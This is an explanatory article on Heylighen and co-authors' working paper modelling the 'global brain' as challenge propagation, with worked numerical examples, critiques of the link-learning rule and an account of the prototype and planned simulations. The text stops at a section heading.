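# "Foundations for a Mathematical Model of the Global Brain" by Francis Heylighen and co-authors

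## What is the paper, and what did it set out to model?

*Foundations for a Mathematical Model of the Global Brain: architecture, components, and specifications* is a working paper by Francis Heylighen, Evo Busseniers, Viktoras Veitas, Clément Vidal and David R. Weinbaum. All five belonged to the Global Brain Institute, a research group at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB). They proposed a mathematical model, meant for computer simulation, of how people and machines linked by the Internet could become collectively more intelligent. The paper is number 2012-05 in the institute's series, but the text now in circulation is a later version dated 10/3/14 (10 March 2014, in the Belgian day-month order). By then the group already had a first simulation, whose results Busseniers was due to present at the institute's seminar in May 2013.

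A week before that presentation, Heylighen gave a talk with the same title as the paper. *Foundations for a Mathematical Model of the Global Brain* defines the global brain as the distributed intelligence that emerges from the network of all people on the planet, joined by the Internet and related technologies. In *Towards a Global Brain* (2014), a talk at a summer school in Montreal, Heylighen explained distributed intelligence as an ability to solve problems and process information that arises from the coordinated interactions of people and computers and is not located in any one of them. In a 2011 interview on the site of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), he told the AI researcher Ben Goertzel that whenever a person or group needs to do something and does not know how, the global brain would suggest a range of more or less adequate approaches. Much of the discussion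 after the Montreal talk was about whether such a system could feel anything, but the mathematical model does not depend on the answer.

### From metaphor to model

In *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, Heylighen traces the comparison of society with a living body from Aristotle to the nineteenth-century philosopher Herbert Spencer, who built a sociology on the postulate that society is an organism. Later writers extended the comparison to the nervous system. The British physicist Peter Russell coined the expression "global brain" in a 1982 book of that name, and he and the complexity theorist Gottfried Mayer-Kress argued that a new level of organisation appears once enough components, whether neurons or people, communicate fast enough. Heylighen considered this analogy coarse because it did not explain how or why the new level would emerge.

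Heylighen's own first attempt at a mechanism was *The World-Wide Web as a Super-Brain* (Heylighen and Bollen, 1996), a conference paper with Johan Bollen, then a colleague at his university. It compared hyperlinks to associations in memory. According to a rule named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, concepts that people often use together become more strongly connected in the brain. Heylighen and Bollen proposed that links between Web pages should similarly gain strength when many users follow them and lose it when few do. New links would come from simple guesses. If a user goes from page A to B and then to C, direct links from A to C and from B back to A are plausible candidates. The system would constantly generate such candidates and show users only those that gained enough strength.

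Bollen and Heylighen (1996) tried this on a small scale in *Algorithms for the self-organisation of distributed, multi-user networks*. In their experiments, several thousand people browsed networks of English nouns over the Internet. The links between words were random at first, but the users' choices gradually turned them into a network of related meanings. Heylighen and Bollen then had the computer play a word-guessing game using a similar network of 150 words. Given the clues "control" and "society", it answered "government". In *From World-Wide Web to Global Brain*, a popular account of the work, Heylighen judged that it played about as well as a human within the limits of its vocabulary. This is decent evidence that reinforcement through use can organise a network without an editor, but the experiments tested associations between words, not how groups of people solve problems together.

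The 1996 super-brain paper also gave people a role, in a short passage near the end. Heylighen and Bollen imagined a Web that would check its own contents for gaps and contradictions, find the people most likely to understand the issue, and direct their attention to it. It would also help users answer one another's questions by "locating the right person at the right time". Earlier, the paper describes software agents, small programs that would take a user's question, search documents across the Web and return the best matches. Both ideas reappear in the 2012 model, but the nodes of the network are now people and devices instead of the words used in the earlier experiments. A link now grows stronger when the receiver benefits from what arrives through it, rather than whenever somebody uses it.

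### The Global Brain Institute

The institute behind the model opened in January 2012, with Heylighen as director. It grew out of the Global Brain Group and Heylighen's research group at the VUB, called Evolution, Complexity and Cognition. According to web3.lu's *Global Brain Project* (2013), Heylighen and Goertzel founded the Global Brain Group in 1996 as a discussion forum for the few researchers then working on the subject, and it held its first international conference in 2001.

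The Yuri Milner Foundation funded the institute, which is housed in the Center Leo Apostel (CLEA), a transdisciplinary research department of the VUB. According to CLEA's page *global brain and the future information society*, the donation was substantial and made the institute possible. The page doesn't give a sum.

Michael Peters, a philosopher of education, lists four objectives of the institute in PESA Agora's *Wiring the global brain* (2019). The researchers were to develop a theory of the global brain as a long-term vision of the information society, build "a mathematical and simulation model" of its dynamics, survey the social and technical developments that affect it, and investigate how those developments affect things such as education, democracy, peace and well-being. Working paper 2012-05 falls under the second objective. Heylighen also had a philosophical reason to want mathematics.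 Heylighen and Beigi (2018), in *Mind outside Brain*, cite the paper as an example of stating ideas about distributed minds precisely enough to test and apply them, instead of leaving them to philosophers' thought experiments.

### Challenge propagation

"Foundations for a Mathematical Model of the Global Brain" sets out to formalise an idea from an earlier paper in the same series, Heylighen's 2012-01, *Challenge Propagation: a new paradigm for modeling distributed intelligence*. Traditional theories of problem solving follow a single agent, a person or a program, who searches a space of possible steps until one leads to a solution. Heylighen instead follows a single problem as it passes from agent to agent. A reviewer, in Athabasca University's *challenge propagation towards a theory of distributed intelligence and the global brain*, quotes the key sentence from a version of the argument,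 "we will consider a challenge traveling (propagating) across a space of agents".

"Challenge" is deliberately broader than "problem" and covers anything that gives an agent a reason to act, whether a danger or an opportunity. Heylighen and Beigi give the examples of a poisonous snake, which calls for running away, and a tasty treat, which calls for eating. An agent can deal with either of these alone, but building a house takes several agents. An architect can draw the plan, which becomes a new challenge for the contractor, whose work creates further challenges for the carpenter and the plumber. In the model's terms, the challenge propagates until none of it is left to deal with.

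Heylighen and Beigi also follow a client's request through an office. John takes the call. He recognises the type of request but knows nothing more about it, so he passes it to Ann, who knows the field better. Ann sees what the request depends on and knows that her colleague Barbara is the expert in that. Barbara recognises a type of problem that Tom's department handles, Tom recommends a remedy, and Jane carries it out. The client is satisfied, yet nobody in the office knew at the start that this request needed that remedy. If Barbara were working in another room and Ann could not reach her by phone, the client would get no answer, although all the necessary knowledge would still be in the building. Heylighen and Beigi conclude that the connections between people are part of an organisation's knowledge.

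This seems right but incomplete, because in the example Ann already knows whom to call. The 2012 model addresses how such connections arise when nobody has set them up in advance.

### The central assumption

In the 2013 talk, Heylighen said the model assumes that the network becomes "increasingly efficient in routing the right information to the right ...". As routing improves, problems and opportunities reach people who can act on them, and the network as a whole becomes more intelligent.

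In the office example, Ann might be new and not know who specialises in what, so she forwards requests more or less at random. Each time Barbara can act on a request and benefits from it, the connection from Ann to Barbara strengthens. Connections to colleagues who can do nothing with Ann's requests weaken. After enough requests, Ann sends most of them to Barbara, although no manager has told her to. Each adjustment involves only a sender, a receiver and the outcome of their exchange, but the resulting order extends over the whole network. Heylighen and Bollen had already pointed to this combination of local rules and global order in 1996. Requests keep moving because each agent has limited skills and needs, and so leaves part of a challenge's possible benefit for whoever receives it next.

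This is what the absence of central control means in the model. In the historical review, Heylighen made the same claim about the real network, where it is harder to establish: "No individual, organization or machine is in control of this system".

One listener in Montreal asked about spam and false information, which also spread from person to person with many people's help. A reply under the talk's abstract, apparently Heylighen's, points out that the rule has changed since 1996, so that a link now grows only if the receiver benefits from what came through it. Since nobody benefits from spam, people come to trust its sender less. The rule handles spam fairly well, but it works less well against a false story that readers enjoy, because they may well count the enjoyment as a benefit, and then the link to whoever sent it would grow.

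The reviewer at Athabasca University liked the theory but doubted some of its examples. Heylighen had presented open-source software as a case of self-organisation, and the reviewer objected that a very small group of people controls the development of Linux, the best-known open-source operating system, through rigid procedures. Challenges do pass among many Linux programmers, but along routes that somebody designed, as in most offices. Such cases support the claim that a network can solve a problem piecemeal, but they don't show whether the routes would have formed without a designer.

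The reviewer also wondered whose challenge it is when a whole collective is at work, and what would count as success for the collective. In the model, the collective has no goal of its own. It does well to the extent that its members satisfy their own needs, which differ from agent to agent, as another of the replies under the Montreal abstract explains.

Peters found the idea of a global brain attractive but incomplete, because large technology companies were buying up the undersea cables that carry nearly all Internet traffic, and he argued that whoever owns the cables will govern the Internet. Heylighen had conceded a related point in the 2011 interview, where he called commercial secrecy a major obstacle. As long as Google and Amazon keep their ranking methods secret, outsiders can hardly detect whether a recommendation serves the user or the company. A model in which links respond only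 to the receiver's benefit leaves out these commercial interests. I read it as a picture of how routing could improve under favourable conditions, not as a description of the Internet in 2012.

### Vectors, matrices and networks

The authors express all this with some standard mathematical tools, and the basic versions require only multiplication and addition.

A vector is a list of numbers in a fixed order. If a household has 2 loaves of bread and 5 logs of firewood, its situation can be written as the vector (2, 5), with bread first and wood second. If it needs 6 loaves and 3 logs, its need is the vector (6, 3). Subtracting the need from the situation, entry by entry, gives (−4, +2), which means the household is four loaves short and has two logs to spare. The model describes a challenge as such a difference, where a negative number stands for a problem and a positive one for an opportunity.

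A matrix is a table of numbers that turns one vector into another. For example, the matrix with rows (0.5, 0) and (0, 1) turns the household's (−4, +2) into (−2, +2). To get the first entry of the new vector, one multiplies each number in the first row by the matching entry of the old vector and adds the results, so 0.5 times −4 plus 0 times 2 gives −2. The second row gives 0 times −4 plus 1 times 2, which is 2. This matrix could describe a baker who can make up half of any shortage of bread and has no use for wood. The paper represents agents' skills as matrices in a comparable way, and what remains after one agent's work can go on to the next.

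A network is a set of points with lines between them. It is directed if the lines are arrows, so that Ann may send requests to Barbara without Barbara ever sending any to Ann. It is weighted if each arrow has a number for its strength. Suppose Ann has an arrow of weight 3 to Barbara and one of weight 1 to Tom, and she chooses between them with probability proportional to the weights. Barbara then receives, on average, three of every four requests. If Barbara's successes raise her weight to 7 while Tom's stays at 1, she receives seven of every eight.

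## How do agents, challenges and links work in the model?

The model combines these tools in a cycle that starts when a challenge arrives and ends when the link that carried it changes. The symbols below are for ease of explanation and may differ from the paper's notation.

### One cycle, from arrival to learning

New challenges come from a random generator, which represents the outside world. It gives agents situations that no agent in the network has produced, much like an illness or a lucky find in a person's life. All other challenges come from agents that have already worked on a situation and passed it on.

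Let s be the situation vector and n the agent's need vector. In the 2013 talk, Heylighen specified that s represents a phenomenon "as presently experienced by the agent". The challenge is the difference between them:

c = s − n

The same situation can therefore be a different challenge for each agent. The household with 2 loaves and 5 logs faced (−4, +2). A neighbour who needs 1 loaf and 8 logs would face (+1, −3) in the same house, with one loaf too many and three logs too few. When an agent passes on a challenge, it passes on the situation, and the receiver subtracts its own need from it.

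The agent then multiplies the challenge by its processing matrix M, which represents its skills:

c′ = M c

Its benefit b is the distance by which this brings the challenge closer to zero. If |c| stands for the sum of the absolute values in c (the entries added up without their minus signs), then

b = |c| − |c′|

An agent gains by bringing a positive number down to zero, because a positive number stands for an opportunity that nobody has used yet. Two spare logs do the household no good until someone burns or sells them, and after that the opportunity is gone.

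A matrix can also describe skills that use one component to fix another. Suppose a baker heats the oven with wood and needs one log per loaf. The matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 0) turns (−4, +2) into (−2, 0), because the two spare logs become two loaves. The baker's benefit is 4. If a neighbour who only wants a warm room receives the challenge first and burns the logs, the neighbour gains 2, and the baker receives (−4, 0) and can do nothing with it. The total benefit is then 2 instead of 4, even though the people and their skills are the same. So good routing depends partly on who receives a challenge and partly on the order in which they receive it.

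After processing, the situation has become c′ + n and may pass to another agent. The strength of the link from agent A to agent B, written w(A,B), sets how likely B is to receive it. Problems travel until they reach someone who can solve them, and opportunities travel until they reach someone who wants them. In *Towards an Intelligent Network for Matching Offer and Demand*, a later paper that cites the 2012 model, Heylighen illustrates both directions with a person looking for a date. The person asks Carl, who asks Lisa, who asks her friends, until one of them knows a suitable candidate. Alternatively, one of those friends introduces somebody to Lisa, who introduces him to Carl, and he reaches the person without anyone having searched for him.

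Halving a problem never brings it exactly to zero, so the journey needs another end point. In the later paper, a challenge counts as resolved when no further improvement is worth the investment.

Finally, the link learns. In its simplest form the rule is

new w(A,B) = old w(A,B) + r × (benefit of A + benefit of B)

where r is the learning rate, a small number that sets how much a single exchange matters. An exchange that leaves the two agents worse off overall gives a negative sum and weakens the link. Heylighen also wanted counterproductive links to disappear eventually.

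### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not simulation results. All needs are zero, so every agent faces the same challenge, which equals the situation. Benefit is the reduction in the sum of the components' absolute values. The challenge (−4, 0, 2) contains a problem of size 4 and an opportunity of size 2. Agent A's only skill is halving the first component. Agent B can cut the third to a quarter of its value.

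| Stage | Challenge | Sum of absolute values | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives at A | (−4, 0, 2) | 6 | |
| After A | (−2, 0, 2) | 4 | 2 |
| After B | (−2, 0, 0.5) | 2.5 | 1.5 |

Together the two agents extract 3.5, whereas A alone would extract 2. Suppose the link from A to B starts with a strength of 0.30 and the learning rate is 0.02. The link then gains 0.02 × 3.5 = 0.07 and rises to 0.37.

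If link strength is the probability of transmission, this small change makes the network more intelligent in the model's sense. Before the exchange, a challenge of this kind arriving at A would yield 2 + 0.30 × 1.5 = 2.45 on average. Afterwards it yields about 2.56. The whole improvement comes from the link, since neither agent has become more skilled. After ten such exchanges, the link would reach 1 and the average yield 3.5. An eleventh would push the probability above 1, so a working program also needs a cap on link strength or a way to rescale the links that leave each agent.

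A third agent's gain depends on whether the challenge's components are rival. Processing uses up a rival component, such as firewood, but a non-rival one, such as a recipe, keeps its full value for the next agent. Suppose agent C has the same skill as B and receives the challenge after B. If the third component is rival, C finds 0.5 left, reduces it to 0.125 and gains 0.375. If it is non-rival, C finds the original 2 and gains 1.5, as B did.

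Agents with B's skill can extract at most 2 in total from the rival component, however many of them share it, whereas each new receiver of the non-rival component adds another 1.5, without limit. A network can therefore greatly raise its measured intelligence by copying one useful piece of information to everybody, which is something the Internet does well. A high total may therefore come from a lot of copying and very little joint problem solving.

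### The adjustable parts

People receive more requests than they can deal with. In the model, incoming challenges wait in a queue, which represents the agent's limited attention. The agent selects one based on the challenge's intensity, the agent's assumed skill in dealing with it, and trust in the sender.

One simple way to combine these criteria is to multiply them. Suppose three challenges are waiting for B. The largest is (−10, 0, 0), but B has no skill with the first component and expects to gain nothing. The second, (0, 0, 4), comes from a near stranger whom B trusts at 0.3. B's skill would yield 3, and multiplying by trust gives 0.9. The smallest, (0, 0, 2), comes from a colleague whom B trusts at 0.8. It scores 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2, so B picks it. Sensible people often treat email this way, but an important message from a stranger can then wait a long time. Since the skill is only *assumed*,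 an overconfident agent may also keep choosing work that it does badly.

The queue also partly makes up for a weakness in the processing rule. Because the rule works by multiplication, it sets no limit on an agent's capacity, so a baker who can halve a shortage of four loaves can also halve a shortage of four thousand. Handling challenges one at a time limits how many an agent deals with, but not how large they are.

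Agents have three further settings, "IQ", a preference vector and "mood", which give them something like a character. "IQ" is most naturally read as general ability rather than skill with one kind of challenge, so an agent with a high IQ would leave only a small remainder of every component. The preference vector sets which kinds of challenge an agent favours, so two equally skilled agents may choose differently from the same queue. "Mood" suggests a temporary disposition that makes an agent respond differently at different times. Heylighen described a collective version of this in a signed comment on *Towards a Global Brain*, the Montreal talk. He cited research by Johan Bollen in which a positive mood on Twitter predicted a rise in the stock market, and he interpreted the good mood as readiness to take more risks.

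Raising every agent's IQ raises the total benefit even if challenges travel at random, so only a comparison at constant IQ can show whether link learning has improved routing.

### Markets and reputation

The authors planned two extensions, a market and a reputation mechanism. Each would deal with something that the basic cycle leaves to chance.

In the basic cycle, A has no reason to send the remainder to B. The link just sets the probability that A sends it. A market would give A a reason. The opportunity that A cannot use is worth 1.5 to B, so both gain at any price between 0 and 1.5. At a price of 0.5, A ends up with 2.5 and B with 1. The total is still 3.5, but A now earns something by finding the right receiver. Payment could also go the other way, as when a household pays a plumber to take over a problem.

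Prices measure what people can pay, so economic demand, as Heylighen wrote in the later paper, "ignores the desires of agents that lack money". In the model's terms, an agent with a large negative challenge and no money would have trouble attracting a solver, however much benefit the solution would bring. Heylighen's later work therefore moved towards matching offers and needs without money.

Link strength records only what happened between two particular agents, so C learns nothing from B's long, good experience with A. With a reputation mechanism, C could start from what others report and skip most of the trial and error. But reputation would also spread mistakes faster. If the first few agents to deal with A were unlucky, or lied, A might get few chances to improve its reputation. *The offer network protocol* (2016) kept the idea after the change of direction, listing reputation systems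 and reinforcement learning in its roadmap.

### Can needs be put into numbers?

A participant in the Montreal discussion doubted that mathematics could capture people's needs, because they depend so much on culture and personal experience. Different groups may care about different things, which would make any "global needs" very hard to assess. An unsigned reply described the agents' needs as mostly variations around a common default.

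The reply deals with variety but not with measurement. Benefits can be added only if one unit of bread is worth as much as one unit of firewood, or of company. In the worked example, A seemed to contribute slightly more than B (2 against 1.5). If someone had counted the third component in quarters, the challenge would have been (−4, 0, 8) and B's contribution would have been 6, although only the unit had changed. Comparing agents raises the same problem, because an agent who describes every need in large numbers will appear to gain more from the same help.

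This is tolerable in a simulation, where everyone knows that the programmer chooses the numbers. It becomes serious when someone applies the measure to real people, because the choice of units then determines whose problems look big.

Needs can also change. If the challenge is s − n, an agent can remove it by improving its situation or by coming to want what it already has. Busseniers (2014), in *Hierarchical organization versus self-organization*, built a separate and much simpler simulation in which agents adjusted their needs. Each agent had a list of ones and zeros showing which products it needed, and its fitness was the number of needed products that its neighbours supplied. At every step the program tried ten random changes to the list and kept the best. Each change swapped two places in the list, so the number of products an agent needed stayed the same. This is a reasonable model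 of a species adapting to its niche, but it is more troubling when applied to people, because a poor person who has given up hoping for a doctor would count as better off.

### Does the network reinforce spam and error?

In the Montreal discussion, the reply on spam was that a link strengthens only if the receiver benefits. The simple learning rule above does not guarantee this, because it adds the sender's benefit to the receiver's. If sender A gains 2 and receiver B gains nothing, the link still rises from 0.30 to 0.34. A spammer who profits from sending would therefore strengthen links to people who get nothing out of it. To match the reply, the rule needs an extra condition that the link grows only when B benefits and shrinks when B loses.

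Error is harder to handle, because the situation vector describes what the agent *experiences*. For example, a patient's worry about a symptom might have size 4. A confident but wrong message from a quack reduces it to 1, so the patient gains 3 and the link from the quack grows. When the illness returns months later, it enters the model as a new challenge, with no connection to the old message. The model would need a way to trace the failure back along the links long after the exchange. Without one, the links can reflect whether a message helped only when the difference shows immediately.

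Reinforcement may also make a network fragile. Another participant asked what would happen if part of the global brain shut down, and an unsigned reply called self-organising networks "intrinsically very robust", because other parts take over from the damaged ones. Busseniers tested a similar case on three fixed networks of 121 nodes by removing nodes and measuring the longest distance between any two that remained. In a hierarchical network, where a few leaders connect many clusters, that distance stayed the same until the 68th random removal. When Busseniers removed the best-connected nodes first, the same network broke apart at step 6.

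If link learning sends most challenges to a few experts, the network may come to resemble the hierarchical one. The reply would then hold for random accidents but not for the loss of those experts. But the test networks did not learn, so we can't tell from them what shape learning would produce.

### Whose benefit?

The reviewer who wondered whose challenge it is when a collective acts also found it hard to see how the values an individual attaches to things could carry over to a group.

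In the model, distributed intelligence is the sum of the benefits that individual agents extract, so the collective doesn't need a goal of its own. Heylighen and Beigi later identified an organisation's collective desire with its "attractor", the state towards which its members' combined actions carry it. This gives the collective a goal, but an arms race also carries its participants towards a certain state, and hardly anyone would say that they desire it. The sum is the better choice for the model because it is based on what individual agents need.

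Still, the sum has a problem when needs conflict. Suppose an office is at 20 degrees, A needs 23 and B needs 17. A turns the heating up to 23 and gains 3. The office is now 6 degrees too warm for B, who turns it down to 17 and gains 6. A turns it back up to 23 and also gains 6. As long as they keep going, the total benefit grows and the links between them get stronger, even though they are only undoing each other's changes. This doesn't show up in the worked example because everyone in it has the same needs.

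A better measure would be how far each agent is from its need at a given moment. In the office, the two distances add up to 6 at every temperature from 17 to 23, so the quarrel would count as no progress. Heylighen acknowledged in the later paper that desires can be inconsistent, as when some people want to farm a patch of forest and others want to protect its species. He saw finding a trade-off or a solution that suits everybody as a task for intelligence. Adding up benefits does not accomplish that task, and it also leaves out losses to anyone who is not on the challenge's route, such as a neighbour whose flat fills with smoke from A's stove.

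A total also doesn't show who gets the benefit. A gain of 3.5 could be 2 for A and 1.5 for B, or 5 for A and a loss of 1.5 for B. The unsigned reply about needs in Montreal combined two different standards. It called the distributed intelligence successful if *all* agents satisfy their needs, but summed up the aim as "the greatest happiness for the greatest number". These standards differ because a network's total happiness can be very high while some of its members get nothing.

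Another of Busseniers's simulations shows how this can happen. Each of the 121 nodes had a shade of grey, and at every step it moved halfway towards the average shade of its neighbours. A node had high fitness if its shade was close to theirs. The hierarchical network had the highest average fitness, 131.7, against 124.4 for a non-hierarchical network and 92.0 for a random one. Fitness also varied most in the hierarchical network, with a standard deviation of 60.3, against 38.1 and 21.4. The leaders had the lowest fitness, because they sat between clusters that had drifted towards different shades. Although its nodes matched their neighbours best on average, the hierarchical network as a whole was the furthest from a common shade.

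## How was the model to be built and tested, and what did the prototype show?

Heylighen and his co-authors planned three stages. They would first build a small prototype in Matlab, a programming environment for vector and matrix calculations. Next they would build a modular simulation on distributed graph databases, which could potentially hold millions of agents and links. Finally, they would compare the simulation with real messages on Twitter, email or Facebook. Only the prototype seems to have produced results.

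### The Matlab prototype

Heylighen wrote that the simulation was meant to explore how agents form "synergetic assemblies", groups that extract more benefit together than their members could alone. Busseniers programmed the prototype and presented it in a May 2013 talk, *Simulating the Global Brain with MATLAB*. The prototype had interchangeable "styles" of processing challenges, sending them and updating the network (Busseniers, 2013). The abstract doesn't list the styles, but one sending style might pick a single receiver with probability proportional to link strength, while another might send a copy to every neighbour. The prototype also had many parameters, such as the learning rate of the links and the percentage of challenges that agents send on.

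Even a modest program of this kind has many possible versions. Three styles each for processing, sending and updating would give 27 combinations. Adding five parameters with five values each would bring the total to 84,375, and each version would need several runs because the challenges are random. Busseniers first varied only one parameter to see whether the results confirmed the group's hypotheses, then explored more of the settings. The main criterion was how much the distributed intelligence increased.

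The wider exploration mattered because some effects depend on two parameters at once. For example, the learning rate makes no difference if agents pass on no challenges, because there are no exchanges to adjust the links, but it may determine which routes form if agents pass on nearly all of them.

Busseniers also looked at the topology of the evolved network, or the pattern of its links. Topology can be studied with measures such as the two Busseniers used in the later comparison of hierarchical and non-hierarchical networks. A node's degree is the number of its neighbours, and its cluster coefficient is the share of all possible links among those neighbours that actually exist. For example, if a person has four friends and three of the six possible friendships among them exist, the person's cluster coefficient is 3/6, or 0.5. Busseniers called a network hierarchical if the coefficient falls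 as the degree rises, because the neighbours of a well-connected node then depend on it to reach one another.

Someone could apply these measures to the prototype to check whether learning had produced a few indispensable go-betweens. They would first have to decide how strong a link must be to count, since the measures in the later paper use neither the weight nor the direction of links.

Busseniers also tried to find out which kinds of agents connect to each other, and this could be the most interesting result. In the worked example, a second agent with A's skill would gain only 1 from what A leaves, whereas B, with a different skill, gains 1.5. If the strongest links in the prototype mostly joined agents with complementary skills, that would be direct evidence of synergetic assemblies, but the abstract doesn't report whether they did.

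In the working paper, the authors report that distributed intelligence increased under their assumptions. The seminar abstract contains no figures, and no written report with figures from these runs seems to be available. We therefore don't know how large the increase was, how many agents took part or which settings produced it.

### Is the increase built in?

After the Montreal talk, one participant in the discussion of *Towards a Global Brain* made the largely correct objection that the simulation seemed to support "a relatively unproblematic assumption", namely that coordination brings greater benefits.

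The total benefit rises as soon as challenges can pass between agents, so connected agents will nearly always do better than isolated ones in this model. In the worked example, agent A alone extracts a benefit of 2, and A and B together extract 3.5, even before learning has changed any links.

Link learning then adds to the total because links grow more when the receiver gains more. Suppose A can pass a remainder either to B, who would gain 3, or to C, who would gain 1. Both links have strength 1, so A chooses each receiver half the time and the average gain is 2. After each exchange, the link that A used grows by 0.1 times the receiver's gain. If A chooses B, that link rises to 1.3 and the expected gain from the next remainder is 2.13. If A chooses C, that link rises to 1.1 and the expected gain falls to 1.95. The average of the two is 2.04, slightly more than before.

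The same holds for any number of receivers. If r is the learning rate and W the combined strength of A's outgoing links, then for small r

expected rise in average gain per exchange ≈ (r / W) × variance of the gains

The variance measures how much the receivers' gains differ, weighting each receiver by its chance of being chosen. It is never negative, so the average gain tends to rise until A sends nearly everything to the best receiver. The same equation describes natural selection, with fitness in place of gain. If a simulation used this rule with fixed gains and showed no increase, it would probably contain a programming error.

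However, the formula leaves out any benefit gained after the first receiver. Suppose A can send a remainder to C, who gains 1 and leaves nothing for anyone else, or to D, who gains nothing but always passes it to E, who gains 3. D is like a receptionist who can't solve a problem but knows who can. At first, A chooses each half the time, so the average gain is 2. The simple learning rule strengthens a link based only on the benefits to its own sender and receiver, so the link to C grows faster than the link to D. Eventually A sends almost everything to C, and the average gain falls from 2 towards 1.

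So we should expect an increase when the best receiver is one step away, but it is much less certain when challenges need go-betweens. The second case is the important one because the global brain is supposed to help mostly with problems whose solvers are hard to find. If the prototype's agents often needed go-betweens and the total still rose, the result would be more impressive than the participant thought. The missing details could show whether that happened.

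Another commenter objected that the theory assumes "win win" dealings between people, which are not always possible. Running the model with agents whose needs conflict would be a good way to test how much the theory depends on this assumption.

### More informative comparisons

The most useful comparison would be with a network that has the same agents and receives the same challenges, but can't learn because its link strengths stay fixed. Any difference in total benefit would then come from learning.

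It could still come from agents learning to pass on more challenges or learning whom to send them to. If link strength is the probability of transmission, as in the worked example, successful exchanges make agents pass on more challenges, and this alone raises the total. One could separate the two effects by randomly shuffling the link strengths among the existing links after learning. This would keep the same set of strengths but remove what the agents had learned about whom to send challenges to. If the shuffled network did nearly as well as the original, the agents would have learned to send more challenges, with little improvement in choosing recipients.

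Busseniers addressed a similar problem in the later study of fixed networks. The longest distance in the non-hierarchical network stayed the same through only 33 random removals, compared with 68 for the hierarchical network. The non-hierarchical network also had fewer links (928 against 1,025), which could have explained the difference, so Busseniers built another one with 1,150 links. Its longest distance changed at step 45, still well before the hierarchical network's, so the number of links was only part of the explanation. The study's simulation of agents that adjust their needs also had two versions, one with propagation and one without. A similar pair would be just as useful for the challenge model.

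The study also shows that the ranking of networks can depend on the measure of success. In the simulation with shades of grey, the random network had the lowest average fitness but came closest to a common shade. The average difference between a node and the rest of the network was 0.0078 in the random network, 0.0126 in the non-hierarchical one and 0.0353 in the hierarchical one. A similar reversal could go unnoticed in the prototype, whose main criterion is the increase in distributed intelligence.

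It would also help to know when learning fails. With a learning rate of 0.1 in the example of B and C, one unlucky choice of C lowers B's chance of receiving the next remainder from 50% to about 48%. A learning rate of 10 lowers that chance to about 8%, and A may stay with the worse receiver for a long time. Total benefit might therefore rise with the learning rate at first and then fall. It would be useful to know where it peaks, and how quickly a network recovers when needs change and its old routes no longer suit them.

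In response to the institute's work, Cliff Joslyn of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States argued in *Modeling Global Control Systems* (2014) that a network model fits both brains and societies, because both consist of many interacting agents that produce stable patterns. In his view, an organism would differ from a mere society by having a coherent control relation between the whole system and its environment. A body that keeps its temperature steady in cold weather has such a relation.

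A rising total benefit is not evidence of control in this sense, because the agents in the basic model cannot affect which challenges the random generator produces next. To test for control, the programmer would have to let the network act on its surroundings, then disturb those surroundings and see whether the network as a whole restored them. I think this would be a better test of whether the network should be called a "brain", although the authors could reply that their definition requires only distributed intelligence.

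### The larger simulation

A prototype with few agents can store every possible link in one table. This becomes impractical for a million agents, because the table would have a trillion entries, most of them zero. A graph database stores only the agents and the links that exist. If each agent had 100 links, the database would hold 100 million links, which a distributed database can spread over many computers.

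The institute called its software for this stage ChallProp, short for challenge propagation. Veitas wrote a separate paper on the software architecture and presented the project at the institute's seminar in November 2013. In *ChallProp*, Veitas (2013) explained that the mathematical model so far specified only how individual components behave and interact. The simulation would let researchers study the system as a whole. Veitas expected the system to be "dissipative", meaning that it keeps its order only while something flows through it, as a whirlpool does with water. Here the flow would be information, and the patterns that emerged in it could be interpreted as collective intelligence.

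A steady flow along heavily used routes may carry little that is useful, so this interpretation would still require measuring how much agents benefit from the flow.

Veitas described ChallProp as open-source and modular, so that users could change the parameters and model as many real situations as possible. The group hoped it would become a general tool for simulating collective intelligence. This flexibility suits a model that is still changing, but it makes the model harder to test. If one combination of settings fails to match a real network, another may succeed, so a match is weak evidence for the model unless the researchers chose the settings beforehand.

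The seminar abstract announced a report on the project's current status but gave no results. CLEA also lists a 2013 conference paper by Weinbaum, *A Framework for Scalable Cognition*, whose subtitle describes it as a step "towards the implementation of Global Brain models". In the summer of 2014, the overview of Heylighen's Montreal talk still said that the research group was developing a large-scale simulation environment. PESA Agora printed the same sentence word for word in 2019, so it's poor evidence that the work was still going on. No results from a simulation with millions of agents seem to have been published.

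### Real messages

To compare the model with social media, the authors needed to turn messages into vectors, or lists of numbers, and they chose latent semantic analysis. This method counts how often each word occurs in each document of a large collection, then compresses the resulting table to far fewer dimensions, often a few hundred, so that words from similar contexts get similar vectors. Messages on the same subject then also get similar vectors, even if they share few words.

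The paper's test of success was whether the model could predict how messages spread much better than chance. The project could at least fail this test, whereas the prototype had hardly any way to fail.

But beating chance is a weak test. People tend to forward messages from the same few friends, so a program that only counted past forwards would probably beat chance too, without modeling needs, skills or benefits. The challenge model would have to beat that program to show that its extra parts are useful. It would also need a way to observe benefit, since people forward messages that amuse or anger them as well as ones that help.

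Another difficulty is that the vectors for "I need a plumber" and "I am a plumber looking for work" would probably be close together, because both are about plumbing. The model treats the first as a problem and the second as an opportunity, and is meant to bring the two together. A commenter in Montreal had a similar worry, saying that formalising challenges would "require an elaborate semantic platform". Another participant couldn't tell what hypothesis the group's text analysis project was supposed to test.

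There is no sign that the group ever ran the social-media test. It had trouble even with Wikipedia, whose data are public. A commenter on *Towards a Global Brain* suggested testing the theory on Wikipedia. Someone replying for the institute agreed that the encyclopedia was a nearly ideal example of what the global brain can do, and that many people had already analysed its data. But the institute had "still not found an elegant way" to interpret the data to confirm or disconfirm the challenge propagation model.

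The difficulty is understandable, because the model links one agent to another, while Wikipedia's editors mostly leave their work on a shared page for anyone to find. An earlier reply in the same discussion called this stigmergy, coordination through a shared medium, and Busseniers gives the example of ants that leave scent trails for others to follow. A researcher could count two people as linked if one often edits a page after the other, but the edit history doesn't record what either of them needed or whether they benefited.

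The reply ended by asking for concrete suggestions. It was the last comment in the thread.

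## What became of the model?

While the larger simulation and the comparison with social media stalled, the authors put parts of the model to other uses. Heylighen wrote a forecast of the global brain's arrival, then worked on a system that could perform some of its functions. Veitas and Weinbaum began to question the model's idea of an agent.

### "Return to Eden?"

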